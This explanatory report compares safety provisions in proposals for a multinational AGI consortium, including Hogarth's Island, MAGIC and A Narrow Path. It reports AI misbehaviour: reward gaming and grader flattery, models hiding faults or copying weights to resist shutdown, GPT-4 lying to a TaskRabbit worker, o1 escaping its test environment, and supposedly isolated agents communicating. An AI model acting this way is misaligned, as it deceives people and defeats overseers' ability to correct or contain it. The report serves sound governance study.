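# Safety provisions in proposals for a multinational AGI consortium

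## What a multinational AGI consortium is, and which safety rules to look for

A multinational AGI consortium is a body overseen by several governments that develops advanced artificial intelligence itself, unlike a regulator or inspectorate, which only checks the work of others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Since 2023, researchers, think tanks and campaigners have drawn up plans for such a consortium, often under the name "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva. Many of them argue that states working together could build advanced AI more safely than competing companies do. Whether they could depends on the rules the consortium would have to follow, which vary considerably between plans.

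The proposals also differ somewhat in how they define AGI. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), for instance, defines it as AI that matches the most capable humans at economically valuable mental work.

### Alignment and the fear of losing control

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend and accept correction. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, until its answers score well against examples and feedback, rather than by programming its behaviour line by line. Anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model. Alignment is difficult partly because the score only approximates what the developers want. A model can earn a high score by flattering the people who grade it or by exploiting a flaw in the test, and nobody can yet interpret the weights well enough to rule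 this out.

The fear of losing control builds on that gap. Suppose a system has picked up a slightly wrong goal and works on its own for long stretches, with access to computers and money. Retraining it or switching it off would interfere with that goal, so even without malice the system has a reason to hide the fault or copy its weights somewhere its developers cannot reach. Overseers would probably catch a weak system doing this, but they might not catch one much more capable than they are. If AI systems also take over the research that produces their successors, people have less time to notice a fault before the next generation inherits it.

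How likely this is remains in dispute, but supporters of joint projects agree that there is no reliable method. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, calls safe and reliable frontier AI an unsolved scientific problem. In October 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI* that nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to facts, or that users could not persuade it to break its rules. He took the loss of control over self-improving machines seriously and wanted equal attention for what criminals and terrorists might do with the models then available. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, adds that some harms appear only once people put a system to a particular use.

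"Safety" in these plans covers more than alignment. In this report, a safety provision is any written rule in a proposal that is meant to keep the consortium's AI under control or to limit harm from it.

### Why states might build it together

A developer that stops to fix a safety problem may lose its lead to one that does not, and each developer knows the others face the same risk. One argument for a consortium is that if the leading developers worked in a single project, that project could slow down without losing the lead. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every other big AI company were willing. "I think so," he replied, and he described an old hope that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange. The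 argument for a joint project holds only if the project includes the leading developers, can hold them back, or is far enough ahead to ignore them.

Another argument for a publicly funded laboratory is that it could do work that companies have little reason to pay for. Chatham House lists robustness tests, auditing tools and datasets for finding harmful biases, which benefit everyone but earn little for any single firm that supplies them. Such a laboratory could also continue its safety research when market pressures favour other work.

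Governments also have financial and political reasons to join a consortium. Juijn and colleagues judge that competing in large general-purpose models costs more than any single European government or company can invest. Forethought focuses mainly on the benefits to the United States, which would get better access to allied talent and resources and more legitimacy abroad for its AGI development. US allies would get the technology and a say in how it is governed. All of this would hold even if alignment were easy, so a government could join for these reasons and take little interest in the safety provisions.

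### CERN, Intelsat and the inspectorate

The plans borrow from two existing models of joint ownership. One is CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, a laboratory that its member states run jointly. Its founders wanted to stop European scientists from leaving for America and to give post-war Europe something to unite around, according to CERN's *Our History*. A UNESCO meeting in Paris passed the first resolution in December 1951, twelve states signed the founding Convention in the summer of 1953, and the organisation began in 1954. Slovenia became the 25th member in 2025, according to AlphaGalileo's *CERN welcomes Slovenia as its 25th Member State*. The members share the cost of machines that none could afford alone. The Convention bars work for military requirements and commits CERN to making its results public.

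A Council governs CERN. Each state sends two delegates, one from its government and one representing its scientists. A state has one vote, however much it contributes, and most decisions need a simple majority. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, the Council approves the programme and the budget and appoints the Director-General, who runs the laboratory.

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, gave members with larger stakes more votes. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set it up in 1964 to own and manage a global satellite network. Members contributed capital, paid for their use of the network and received a return. COMSAT, a private company that Congress created for the purpose in 1962, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every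 continent by 1969.

Its members voted in proportion to their investment, which was tied to their use of the system. The 1964 treaty, in the text from Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1966), gives each signatory votes equal to its "quota", a percentage set in an annex. Negotiators based the first quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic, which is why Forethought describes the votes as weighted by usage. A later negotiating paper, *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969), calls the same percentages investment quotas and explains how to bring them into line with actual use. For example, a member with a 3 per cent quota but 4 per cent of the traffic would buy a further 1 per cent of the investment.

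By this calculation, the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. New members could take no more than 17 per cent between them, so the American share could never drop below 50.5 per cent and the United States could block any decision. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5 per cent, so these decisions needed at least some European votes. For some of them, such as those on the budget and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after sixty days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them indefinitely. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

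A majority of states could order a halt to an AI project run under CERN's rules, while early Intelsat's rules would require the agreement of the United States. Neither organisation had to plan for a machine that might work against its operators, so a consortium that borrows either structure has to write its own rules for that risk.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issues nuclear safety standards for countries to enforce through their own laws, supports inspections and peer reviews, and coordinates help in an emergency. Unlike a consortium, an IAEA for AI would check what others build and train no frontier models of its own. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a scheme that combines the two kinds of body. One facility carries out all frontier training runs, while a separate agency verifies that countries follow safe computing practices and lets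 only those that sign up import chips in quantity.

### How the "CERN for AI" label spread

Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" at a United Nations summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). In a New York Times essay that year, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, Marcus complained that university laboratories were too small for the hard problems of AI and that corporate ones spent their effort on things like placing advertisements. The essay proposed an international mission on CERN's scale to teach machines to read; safety was not its purpose. Marcus later remembered the 2017 proposal as focused on medicine, which the essay mentions only in passing. CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, took up the phrase in 2018, and its *CERN for AI* presents it as a call for publicly owned computing infrastructure and research.

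The label became attached to safety in 2023, after ChatGPT brought AI to a mass public. That July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from universities and AI companies, compared four designs for international bodies, including a joint project for safety research. *AI-Relevant Regulation* reports that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, proposed a research body modelled on CERN, and that a petition asked for one in Europe. By October, Marcus was writing of a "CERN for AI safety".

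In Brussels, the phrase "CERN for AI" came to stand for catching up. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in the way CERN does. The International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, dates the promise to 18 July 2024 and published its own plan for a CERN for AI on 4 September. Von der Leyen's stated aim was for Europe to lead the world in AI innovation. In February 2025 she also compared a programme of very large computing centres to CERN. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) that CERN's purpose had been fundamental science, and that its founders had not simply wanted bigger and bigger facilities. The opinion piece *The European Commission is playing with words* went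 further, arguing that none of the Commission's initiatives resembles CERN, because CERN rests on a treaty and is independent of industry and of any single institution. The Commission has since used the phrase for RAISE, which EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* calls a "virtual institute" for AI in science. RAISE has no new building and is meant to connect scientists where they already work.

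The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued the uses of the phrase: 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects. A summary appears in the discussion under the post *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, in a reply that its writer drafted with the AI model Claude. According to that summary, people who say "CERN for AI" may mean any of four things:

- a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial laboratories
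- an international institute that tests models for safety
- a way of making Europe competitive in computing power
- a joint project to build frontier models.

Only the joint project is clearly a multinational AGI consortium. A public laboratory counts only if it develops advanced AI under several governments, and a testing institute does not count even if many states fund it.

The meaning has kept changing. In September 2026 the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos responded to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. Koukoulopoulos calls for publicly funded frontier AI that academics can use free of charge, with extra computing power for projects that apply for it. The post gives four reasons, all of which concern the health of science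 rather than the control of AI. Researchers need confidentiality for sensitive data and assurance that no company's model will absorb their unpublished ideas, while companies reward speed over understanding and keep their strongest systems for a chosen few.

### The proposals

Two early plans would put the most dangerous AI work in one closed place. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, an investor who later chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, suggested that governments confine research on the most powerful systems to a secure facility called the "Island". In October 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed MAGIC, a consortium that would be the only body permitted to develop advanced AI. Miotti returned to the idea with other co-authors in *A Narrow Path* (2024), which proposes a single laboratory within a treaty system meant to prevent the uncontrolled development of superintelligence.

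Other proposals start from existing companies. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wants to merge the frontier efforts into one secure, safe and transparent project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley* (2024), he uses the term "CERN for AI" with some reluctance because it covers such different designs. In 2025, Haydn Belfield proposed a partnership of allied governments and companies under American leadership. The Centre for Future Generations (formerly the International Center for Future Generations) wants a European laboratory for trustworthy AI. The 2024 report by Juijn and colleagues makes the case for it, and the centre's *Building CERN for AI* adds the institutional design. Forethought's March 2025 paper offers Intelsat as a model for an American-led project with allies, but leaves open whether any such project is desirable.

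Two plans do not rely on a single centre or a single superpower. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in 2023 for a network of publicly funded laboratories that would work on safe AI and on defences against out-of-control AI. A 2025 blueprint from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative describes how mid-sized powers could develop advanced AI together.

### Four questions to ask of each proposal

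A plan can assign safety work to a safety division, meaning a unit inside the project with its own mandate, staff or budget for safety. It can instead leave that work to the teams that make the models more capable, or to researchers outside the project. A statement that safety comes first doesn't specify which of these arrangements the plan would use.

**Independent oversight** means review by people whom the project's management does not appoint, direct or dismiss. CERN's Council meets this definition because it appoints the Director-General. But the governments on a similar council for an AGI consortium would be waiting for the AI they had paid for, so independence from management alone would not make them cautious.

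A usable publication rule specifies what is released, what is kept secret and who decides. A laboratory may share the results of its safety research but keep its model weights and the methods that produced them secret. Some plans call for an air gap, the physical separation of a computer system from the internet and other outside networks.

A **pause condition** is a stated finding or event on which training or deployment must stop, with a rule for who decides and how work restarts. Compute thresholds and frontier safety frameworks can look like pause conditions. A compute threshold is a limit on the calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which special rules apply. Juijn and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 10^25 FLOP. Crossing the threshold may trigger nothing more than an extra review. A frontier safety framework is a developer's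 written policy that ties stronger safeguards to rising capabilities. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy. Such a framework works as a pause condition only if it specifies when the developer must stop, who decides, and what must be true before training restarts.

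## The isolated laboratory: Ian Hogarth's "Island" and the MAGIC proposal

Ian Hogarth's plan for a closed AI laboratory takes up three sentences of *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), an essay published in the Financial Times in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and owned a small stake in Anthropic, but he had come to think that a few companies were racing towards superintelligence, which he called "God-like AI", without knowing how to build it safely. He wanted governments to regulate such systems like experiments that alter viruses, which face strict rules and occasional moratoria. He suggested that narrower AI tools could go through something like drug trials.

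Hogarth called his strictest version "the Island" and presented it as a thought experiment. Experts trying to build God-like AI would work inside an air-gapped enclosure with the best security people can devise. Any other attempt to build it would be illegal. A system could be sold "off-island" only once it was provably safe.

Hogarth's essay gives a reason to doubt that anyone could meet that last condition. He recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists asked whether the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, and they knew enough to show that this was almost impossible. He thought nobody could do the same for a large language model, because the field was still in a pre-scientific period. Taken literally, his rule would have kept every such system on the Island as long as that remained true.

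In the essay, Hogarth doesn't say who would check the proof, who would run the facility or how many of its staff would work on safety. The last omission is odd, because he complains that in 2021 the leading laboratories had fewer than 100 alignment researchers between them, about 2 per cent of the staff at DeepMind and 7 per cent at OpenAI. His precedent is CERN, where an intergovernmental organisation took over potentially dangerous research and removed the profit motive, and he says he would support a practical plan to turn the AI companies into something similar. The Island would resemble CERN only in its ownership, because CERN has to publish its results while the Island is meant to contain its work.

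### A monopoly enforced through computing power

Six months later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) developed a similar idea into a short proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They note that AGI has no agreed definition and quote OpenAI's description of it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The legal boundary, however, would depend on computing power.

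The MAGIC proposal calls for a monopoly partly on the grounds that audits of finished models come too late. A system might improve rapidly during training, and governments don't wait for someone to make a biological weapon before they control it. The proposal therefore calls for overseers to monitor development continuously and be able to abort a training run that shows signs of dangerous capabilities. It argues that this requires all such work to happen in one place.

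The other reason is competition. Safer designs would probably take longer to build and do less for the same money, a penalty known as the "safety tax". A monopoly could accept this penalty without losing out to rival systems that have direct internet access and more computing power.

Member states would order cloud-computing providers to block any training run above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to require no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of the jobs they run. States would check one another's enforcement. Later they would also keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse chips, blueprints and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed outside the agreement or broke its rules. Relying on cloud providers assumes that developers rent their computing power. A company with its own data centres, such as Elon Musk's xAI, has no provider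 to block the run, so inspectors would have to enter the sites.

The MAGIC proposal would let every country join and seeks broad participation in the ban, but it would limit the most advanced research to staff chosen for expertise, security clearance, freedom from conflicts of interest and, where possible, a spread of nationalities. A small state would give up the right to build advanced AI in return for a share of the benefits and protection from other people's mistakes. The proposal presents this as a good bargain for countries that a technology race would otherwise sideline. It sets aside political feasibility, beyond suggesting that national bans in the United States and a few other countries could grow into a treaty.

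### The limit of 10^24 FLOP, then and now

In a footnote, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which they justify by the computing power that frontier models used at the time. Hogarth gives the same figure for the largest model of 2022. Miotti's *Taking control* (2023), a follow-up written for Britain's AI Safety Summit, describes that limit as around the size of ChatGPT.

GPT-4 had already passed the limit. Juijn and colleagues estimate its training compute at about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit, and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cites industry analyses that put leading models at that level from GPT-4's release in March 2023. The ban would therefore have made it illegal to train another model of GPT-4's size outside MAGIC. Under the stricter treaty drafted in Miotti's *An international treaty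 to implement a global compute cap* (2023), signatories would also prohibit the possession and use of systems above the limit, which, read literally, would have required OpenAI to switch off GPT-4.

Frontier training runs now far exceed MAGIC's limit. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the limit. It estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, or 1,300 times the limit. At the lower end, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier,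 took less than 10^26 FLOP each.

McCandlish's figure poses a problem for a ban. If a developer can push the frontier with a fifth of the computing power that went into Grok 4, then FLOP are a poor guide to a model's capability, and so to its potential danger. In a LessWrong comment, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying computing power.

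Hausenloy and colleagues anticipated this problem. They accept that better algorithms would weaken the link between computing power and capability, and they propose lowering the limit over time. But each reduction would bring more users under the ban and require inspectors to detect smaller training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how much training a single site could do in a month. At about 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, twenty such runs equal 200 runs at MAGIC's original limit, so the whole site would need less than four hours for each. Adopting the limit would also be more disruptive now than in 2023, when it would have stopped a handful of companies at about the level they had reached. Today it would outlaw training on the scale of several generations of commercial models.

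Developers have begun to discuss measures other than FLOP. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. A laboratory would cross each limit only when its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but noted that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. A cap on loss would therefore miss whatever a model gained at that stage. MAGIC would need some such measure in addition to FLOP, and the proposal does ask for flexible monitoring, but it does not name an alternative.

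### How the laboratory would be guarded

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be among the most secure facilities on Earth. They worry that somebody will steal a powerful model, that staff will leak one by accident, or that a malicious user will turn even a well-designed system to harm. Their rules cover machines, buildings and people:

- Sensitive systems run on specialised, encrypted hardware behind an air gap.
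- Biometric locks, video surveillance and patrols protect a physically isolated site.
- Scientists work in compartments, so that each group knows only its own part of the research.
- Staff pass strict background checks and accept "lifestyle monitoring". The authors' model is the screening of nuclear workers, which covers their finances, psychological fitness and personal connections.
- Non-disclosure agreements carry penalties that include prison, and non-compete clauses bar staff from similar AI projects after they leave.

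Anyone who wanted to share research outside, even with scientists from member countries, would first have to put it through vetting.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that large projects can keep secrets, since the American military concealed it from 1942 to 1946 although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because although the project hid its purpose from the public, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos. MAGIC would face the same kind of threat, since a government that distrusted the consortium would have good reason to recruit someone on its staff. An international workforce would also be harder to screen. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists weaker information security among the possible drawbacks of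 involving more actors, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that inclusion may reduce security.

Some of the MAGIC proposal's other suggestions would break the isolation. A footnote suggests a "compute bank" that would let researchers elsewhere use MAGIC's computing power remotely, and another passage says that researchers could work remotely instead of moving to a single site. Air-gapped machines can't be reached remotely, so MAGIC would have to keep separate computers for these users. The more serious work they did on those computers, the less the main site's isolation would protect.

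The laboratory would stand in a geographically and politically neutral place. The paper gives Singapore as an example, citing its technical expertise, technocratic government, stability and good relations with both the United States and China. But a host government also controls the electricity, the police and the border, and the paper does not address what would stop the host, or a stronger power, from seizing the site, which is a large omission for a facility meant to hold the world's only advanced AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that centralising AI in one organisation could, at worst, make it easier for an oppressive or illegitimate government to monopolise the technology.

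Hausenloy and colleagues admit that centralisation could also slow safety research, since a variety of groups and approaches would probably make faster progress. As an alternative, they propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. That would mean guarding several sites, and they acknowledge some loss of security and control. They don't mention another advantage, which is that a second laboratory with its own methods could look for flaws in the first one's safety case. Few people in a single compartmentalised institution would know enough to do this.

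### The order of research

MAGIC's stated mandate is to build AI as safely as possible, rather than the most powerful models as soon as possible. It would start with experiments on the largest existing models, which in 2023 were at GPT-4's level. Its researchers would look for designs that are easier to interpret and have known limits, while restricting the usual method of training ever larger "black boxes" whose workings nobody understands. Their first goal would be a model that matches existing capabilities and is "provably safe". If they succeeded, they would slowly make their models more capable. If they could not prove safety, MAGIC would stop building and wait for new evidence and breakthroughs.

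This reverses the burden of proof found in company policies. Miotti objects that Responsible Scaling Policies, the frontier safety frameworks that Anthropic and others had begun to publish, presume a model is safe until tests show it is dangerous. Under MAGIC's rule, a test that found nothing wrong would not be enough to continue, and not knowing whether a model was safe would be a reason to stop. On paper this standard is very demanding, and the monopoly is meant to make it practicable.

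Elsewhere in the paper, Hausenloy and colleagues describe a different order of work, in which MAGIC would begin with narrow AI for particular scientific tasks, similar to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It would check the results for safety risks before releasing them and share them with every member. It would turn to powerful general-purpose systems only after automating research in narrow fields, and only if its systems seemed safe enough by then. This approach is attractive because people can check narrow results one at a time. A chemist can test a proposed drug before any patient takes it, but nobody can inspect in advance everything a general-purpose assistant might do.

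The two sequences don't fit together well, because GPT-4 is a general-purpose model and a laboratory that sets out to match it is not starting with narrow science. MAGIC could perhaps study general models inside the isolated laboratory while releasing only narrow ones. That would be a sensible plan, but the MAGIC proposal does not include it.

The programme could also stall at its first step. The MAGIC proposal says that technical progress on safety might be slow, and that its safer designs seem theoretically possible but lack substantial empirical evidence. It sets no time limit for a stop and does not say what the staff would do meanwhile or whether members would keep paying. A long stop would also strain the worldwide ban, because some members would have joined for medicines and economic growth and would be enforcing it on behalf of a laboratory that had stopped building. Meanwhile, better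 algorithms would make it easier to train a forbidden model in secret. Even without commercial rivals, MAGIC could still come under pressure to declare a system safe.

### Who would decide that a system is safe

Hausenloy and colleagues never define "provably safe". A mathematical proof establishes an exactly stated claim from stated assumptions. To prove in this sense that an AI system is safe, someone would have to write down what counts as harm and make assumptions about how people will use the system. An error in either could leave a valid proof of the wrong thing. If MAGIC held itself to this standard, it might never get beyond GPT-4's level. Hausenloy and colleagues also use looser phrases, such as "sufficiently safe". If that is what they mean, MAGIC could meet the rule, but its strictness would depend on the people applying it.

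The later papers take the looser reading. Miotti writes of "compelling affirmative evidence" and suggests that regulators might ask companies working below the ban's threshold to explain how their systems reach conclusions, make a convincing case that the systems cannot deceive people on their own initiative, and show that bypassing the safeguards would cost more than, say, $100,000. He also suggests setting a numerical limit on risk, as regulators do for nuclear plants. These criteria are more usable than the word "proof", but Miotti calls them illustrative and says that experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. He does not say whether MAGIC, which would build the more dangerous systems, would have to meet the same tests.

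The original paper also does not specify who would make the decision. It proposes no council, director, voting rule or outside reviewer. The closest it comes to oversight is a passing mention of a "monitoring agency" that would ensure the use of the best safety techniques, but it does not specify who would appoint the agency or whether the agency could halt a project. MAGIC's stop rule is therefore incomplete as a pause condition. It has a trigger, a failure to prove safety, and a vague condition for restarting, "new evidence and breakthroughs", but no decision-maker. The paper likewise does not specify who could abort a training run or which signs of danger would trigger that power.

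Where Miotti says who would judge whether it is safe to proceed, it is largely the organisation that would build the AI. In *Taking control*, MAGIC could go ahead once its own researchers and "world leaders" had the evidence, although Miotti does not say which leaders or how they would vote. MAGIC would also set the threshold for everyone else and certify the national regulators. Under the draft treaty, member states would meet at least once a year to review the limit, but an international agency would have the power to adjust it. That agency could lift the ban altogether on compelling evidence that it could itself build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Miotti objects that company policies let the company decide what level of risk is worth taking, but an agency that judges its own work has the same conflict of interest, even without shareholders.

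The MAGIC paper presents its plan as one possible vision and expressly leaves out the detailed rules for enforcing a ban, so its silence on independent review need not imply opposition. Miotti's later *A Narrow Path* adds more mechanisms. But the stop rule is MAGIC's main protection against a misaligned system, and because the plan names no decision-maker, nobody can tell how cautious the rule would be. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published four months after the MAGIC paper, similarly argues that much depends on the governance structure of a CERN for AI, and that it is far from clear that existing plans have a satisfactory one.

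Secrecy would make outside review harder to arrange. Anthropic's recent experience with METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, illustrates the difficulty. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers had unusually deep access and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative so that other developers would not see it. Secrecy at MAGIC would be stricter, with prison as a possible penalty for disclosure, and the MAGIC proposal makes no exception for a scientist who thinks that management is about to release something dangerous. Miotti's draft treaty promises to protect whistleblowers, but it defines them as people who report to the state where the work takes place or to a trusted international agency. For MAGIC's staff, that might mean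 the host government or their own employer.

### What isolation can and cannot prevent

There is a strong case for a closed site as protection against theft, leaks and escape. An air gap removes the network route that an outside hacker could use to steal the model weights, or that a misaligned model could use to copy itself elsewhere. Locks and searches make it harder to carry the weights out by hand, and encryption makes a stolen disk less useful. If a training run produces a dangerous model, staff can cut the power before the model reaches outside computers. Miotti's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* compares the arrangement to the high-security laboratories that confine work on lethal pathogens. These barriers are valuable while alignment remains unsolved because they don't depend on anyone understanding the model.

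The comparison with pathogens is limited because a language model, unlike a virus, can communicate with laboratory staff, and it is useful only if people read its output and act on it. Hogarth describes a test from before GPT-4's release in which researchers had the model ask a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. A far more capable system could try to deceive its operators in similar ways, or hide a flaw in code that they later take outside. Partitions within a site can also fail. In August 2026, METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another. An air gap still makes escape much harder, but it should be one of several barriers.

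Isolating the laboratory offers no protection once MAGIC deliberately releases a system. A model might have learned to behave well in tests but would behave differently with real money and real power. If the researchers found nothing wrong and the leaders approved it, member states would deploy a misaligned system even though everyone had followed the security rules.

Isolation could even make that mistake more likely. Hausenloy and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do. They use the remark to criticise black-box models, but it also applies to closed testing. A laboratory whose only users are its own vetted staff would see a narrow range of behaviour, and compartmentalisation would keep many of those staff from sharing what they found. MAGIC could reduce the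 problem by releasing systems in stages, to small groups and for limited purposes, with a way to recall them. The paper proposes no such scheme beyond starting with narrow science.

Miotti later added a "kill switch" for emergencies. Regulators would monitor for danger, raise an alarm and order developers or computing providers to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. They would rehearse every few months, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The switch could limit the damage from a mistaken release if somebody noticed the fault in time and the model ran only on computers that the regulators could reach. Under the MAGIC proposal, however, member states would deploy the finished systems. If each state held its own copy of the weights, a recall would work only if all of them agreed to switch off their copies, including those whose hospitals, armies or tax offices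 depended on the model.

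## A Narrow Path: one laboratory inside a treaty regime

Under Miotti's 2023 draft treaty, a single agency could both build powerful AI and lift the ban on it. *A Narrow Path*, the longer plan Miotti and co-authors published in 2024, splits these jobs between two bodies. An International AI Safety Commission would check that countries followed the rules. A joint laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, would do research too dangerous for private companies. By then Miotti was running ControlAI, a nonprofit he founded to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

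A Narrow Path has three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries would immediately introduce national laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", would add international bodies so that neither rogue developers nor rivalry between states undermines those laws. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", people would build "transformative AI" that stays under human control, once a science of intelligence let them predict what a system could do.

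In Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti defines superintelligence as AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and in many cases smarter than all humans combined. The plan estimates that it could arrive within three to 15 years. Miotti says the 20-year target mainly served to make the authors ask whether their measures would hold for that long, rather than whether each would help a little. He also thinks governments need about that much time to build institutions. Other AI development would continue, and he expects it to automate most labour even without superintelligence.

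### What Phase 0 would prohibit

Phase 0 has four safety conditions: no AIs that improve other AIs, no AIs that can break out of their environment, no "unbounded" AIs, and a limit on how generally intelligent a system may be. Miotti treats the first two as foundational because an AI that could rewrite itself or leave its environment would defeat any other safeguard.

The ban on AIs improving AIs applies to "found systems", A Narrow Path's term for programs, such as ChatGPT, that developers produce by mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. Miotti's clearest example of a violation is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. People could still improve AI themselves, and they could use AI to design chips or to transcribe a meeting about AI development. Courts would settle the cases in between.

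This condition drew the sharpest exchange under the forum post that announced *A Narrow Path*. One reader thought it would stop few threats that the other three conditions missed, and that it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that the definition of found systems considerably reduced the rule's burden because it excluded most software. The response to this was that nearly all useful AI today consists of found systems, so the rule was still onerous.

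A Narrow Path is right that most users would notice little, since the rule lets people use ChatGPT for almost anything except building its successor. The burden would fall on AI developers, and it has grown since 2024. Miotti said then that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up their engineers. By October 2026, METR was assessing how far AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. A ban would now require the leading companies to change how they do most of their work. That makes the ban harder to pass and, if Miotti is right about self-improvement, more important.

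In discussing the rule against breaking out, Miotti cites a September 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI had given the model a faulty hacking exercise that could not be solved as intended. The model gained access to the system running the exercise, started a new environment and solved the problem there. It had crossed one boundary without leaving the server, and people disagreed about whether that counted as an escape. Miotti concludes that outside inspectors, not the company, should decide such cases. Under the plan, a developer that found this ability in a model would have to remove or constrain the ability, and could not keep the model if that failed.

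An AI is "unbounded" if its developer can't say before deployment what it will and won't be able to do. Miotti compares this kind of prediction to engineers calculating how many cars a bridge can carry before anyone drives on it. AlphaFold easily counts as bounded because it only predicts protein structures. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to show that it lacks each capability that regulators consider dangerous or that the law forbids, such as helping to make biological weapons. Miotti leaves the method open, so the developer could use a technique for interpreting the model's workings or prove that the training data contained no chemistry.

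The chemistry example is harder than it sounds, because the developer would have to show that the training data contained no chemistry in novels, news reports or computer code, and that the model could not work out the missing parts or look them up once it was online. Miotti accepts part of this, saying the developer must also show that the model has not derived the knowledge from other text. He thinks general systems can be bounded in principle, but that nobody has done it and that it would be very hard for a full superintelligence. If regulators applied the condition strictly today, they would probably have to refuse most general-purpose models.

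In *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, David Wood (2024) calls the Phase 0 list as good a starting point as any he has seen, but he doubts that it can anticipate everything. New abilities sometimes emerge from apparently simpler systems, and a seemingly harmless modification could produce one. An AI might also mislead the people checking it.

### Licences, data centres and breakout time

The limit on general intelligence would work through licences for training, computing power and applications. Computing power remains the main measure, as it was for MAGIC, but Miotti now wants a second measure to account for gains from better algorithms. Regulators would test AI systems on the tasks that remote workers do. A system that outperformed the workers would count as having crossed a compute threshold, however little computing power its training had used.

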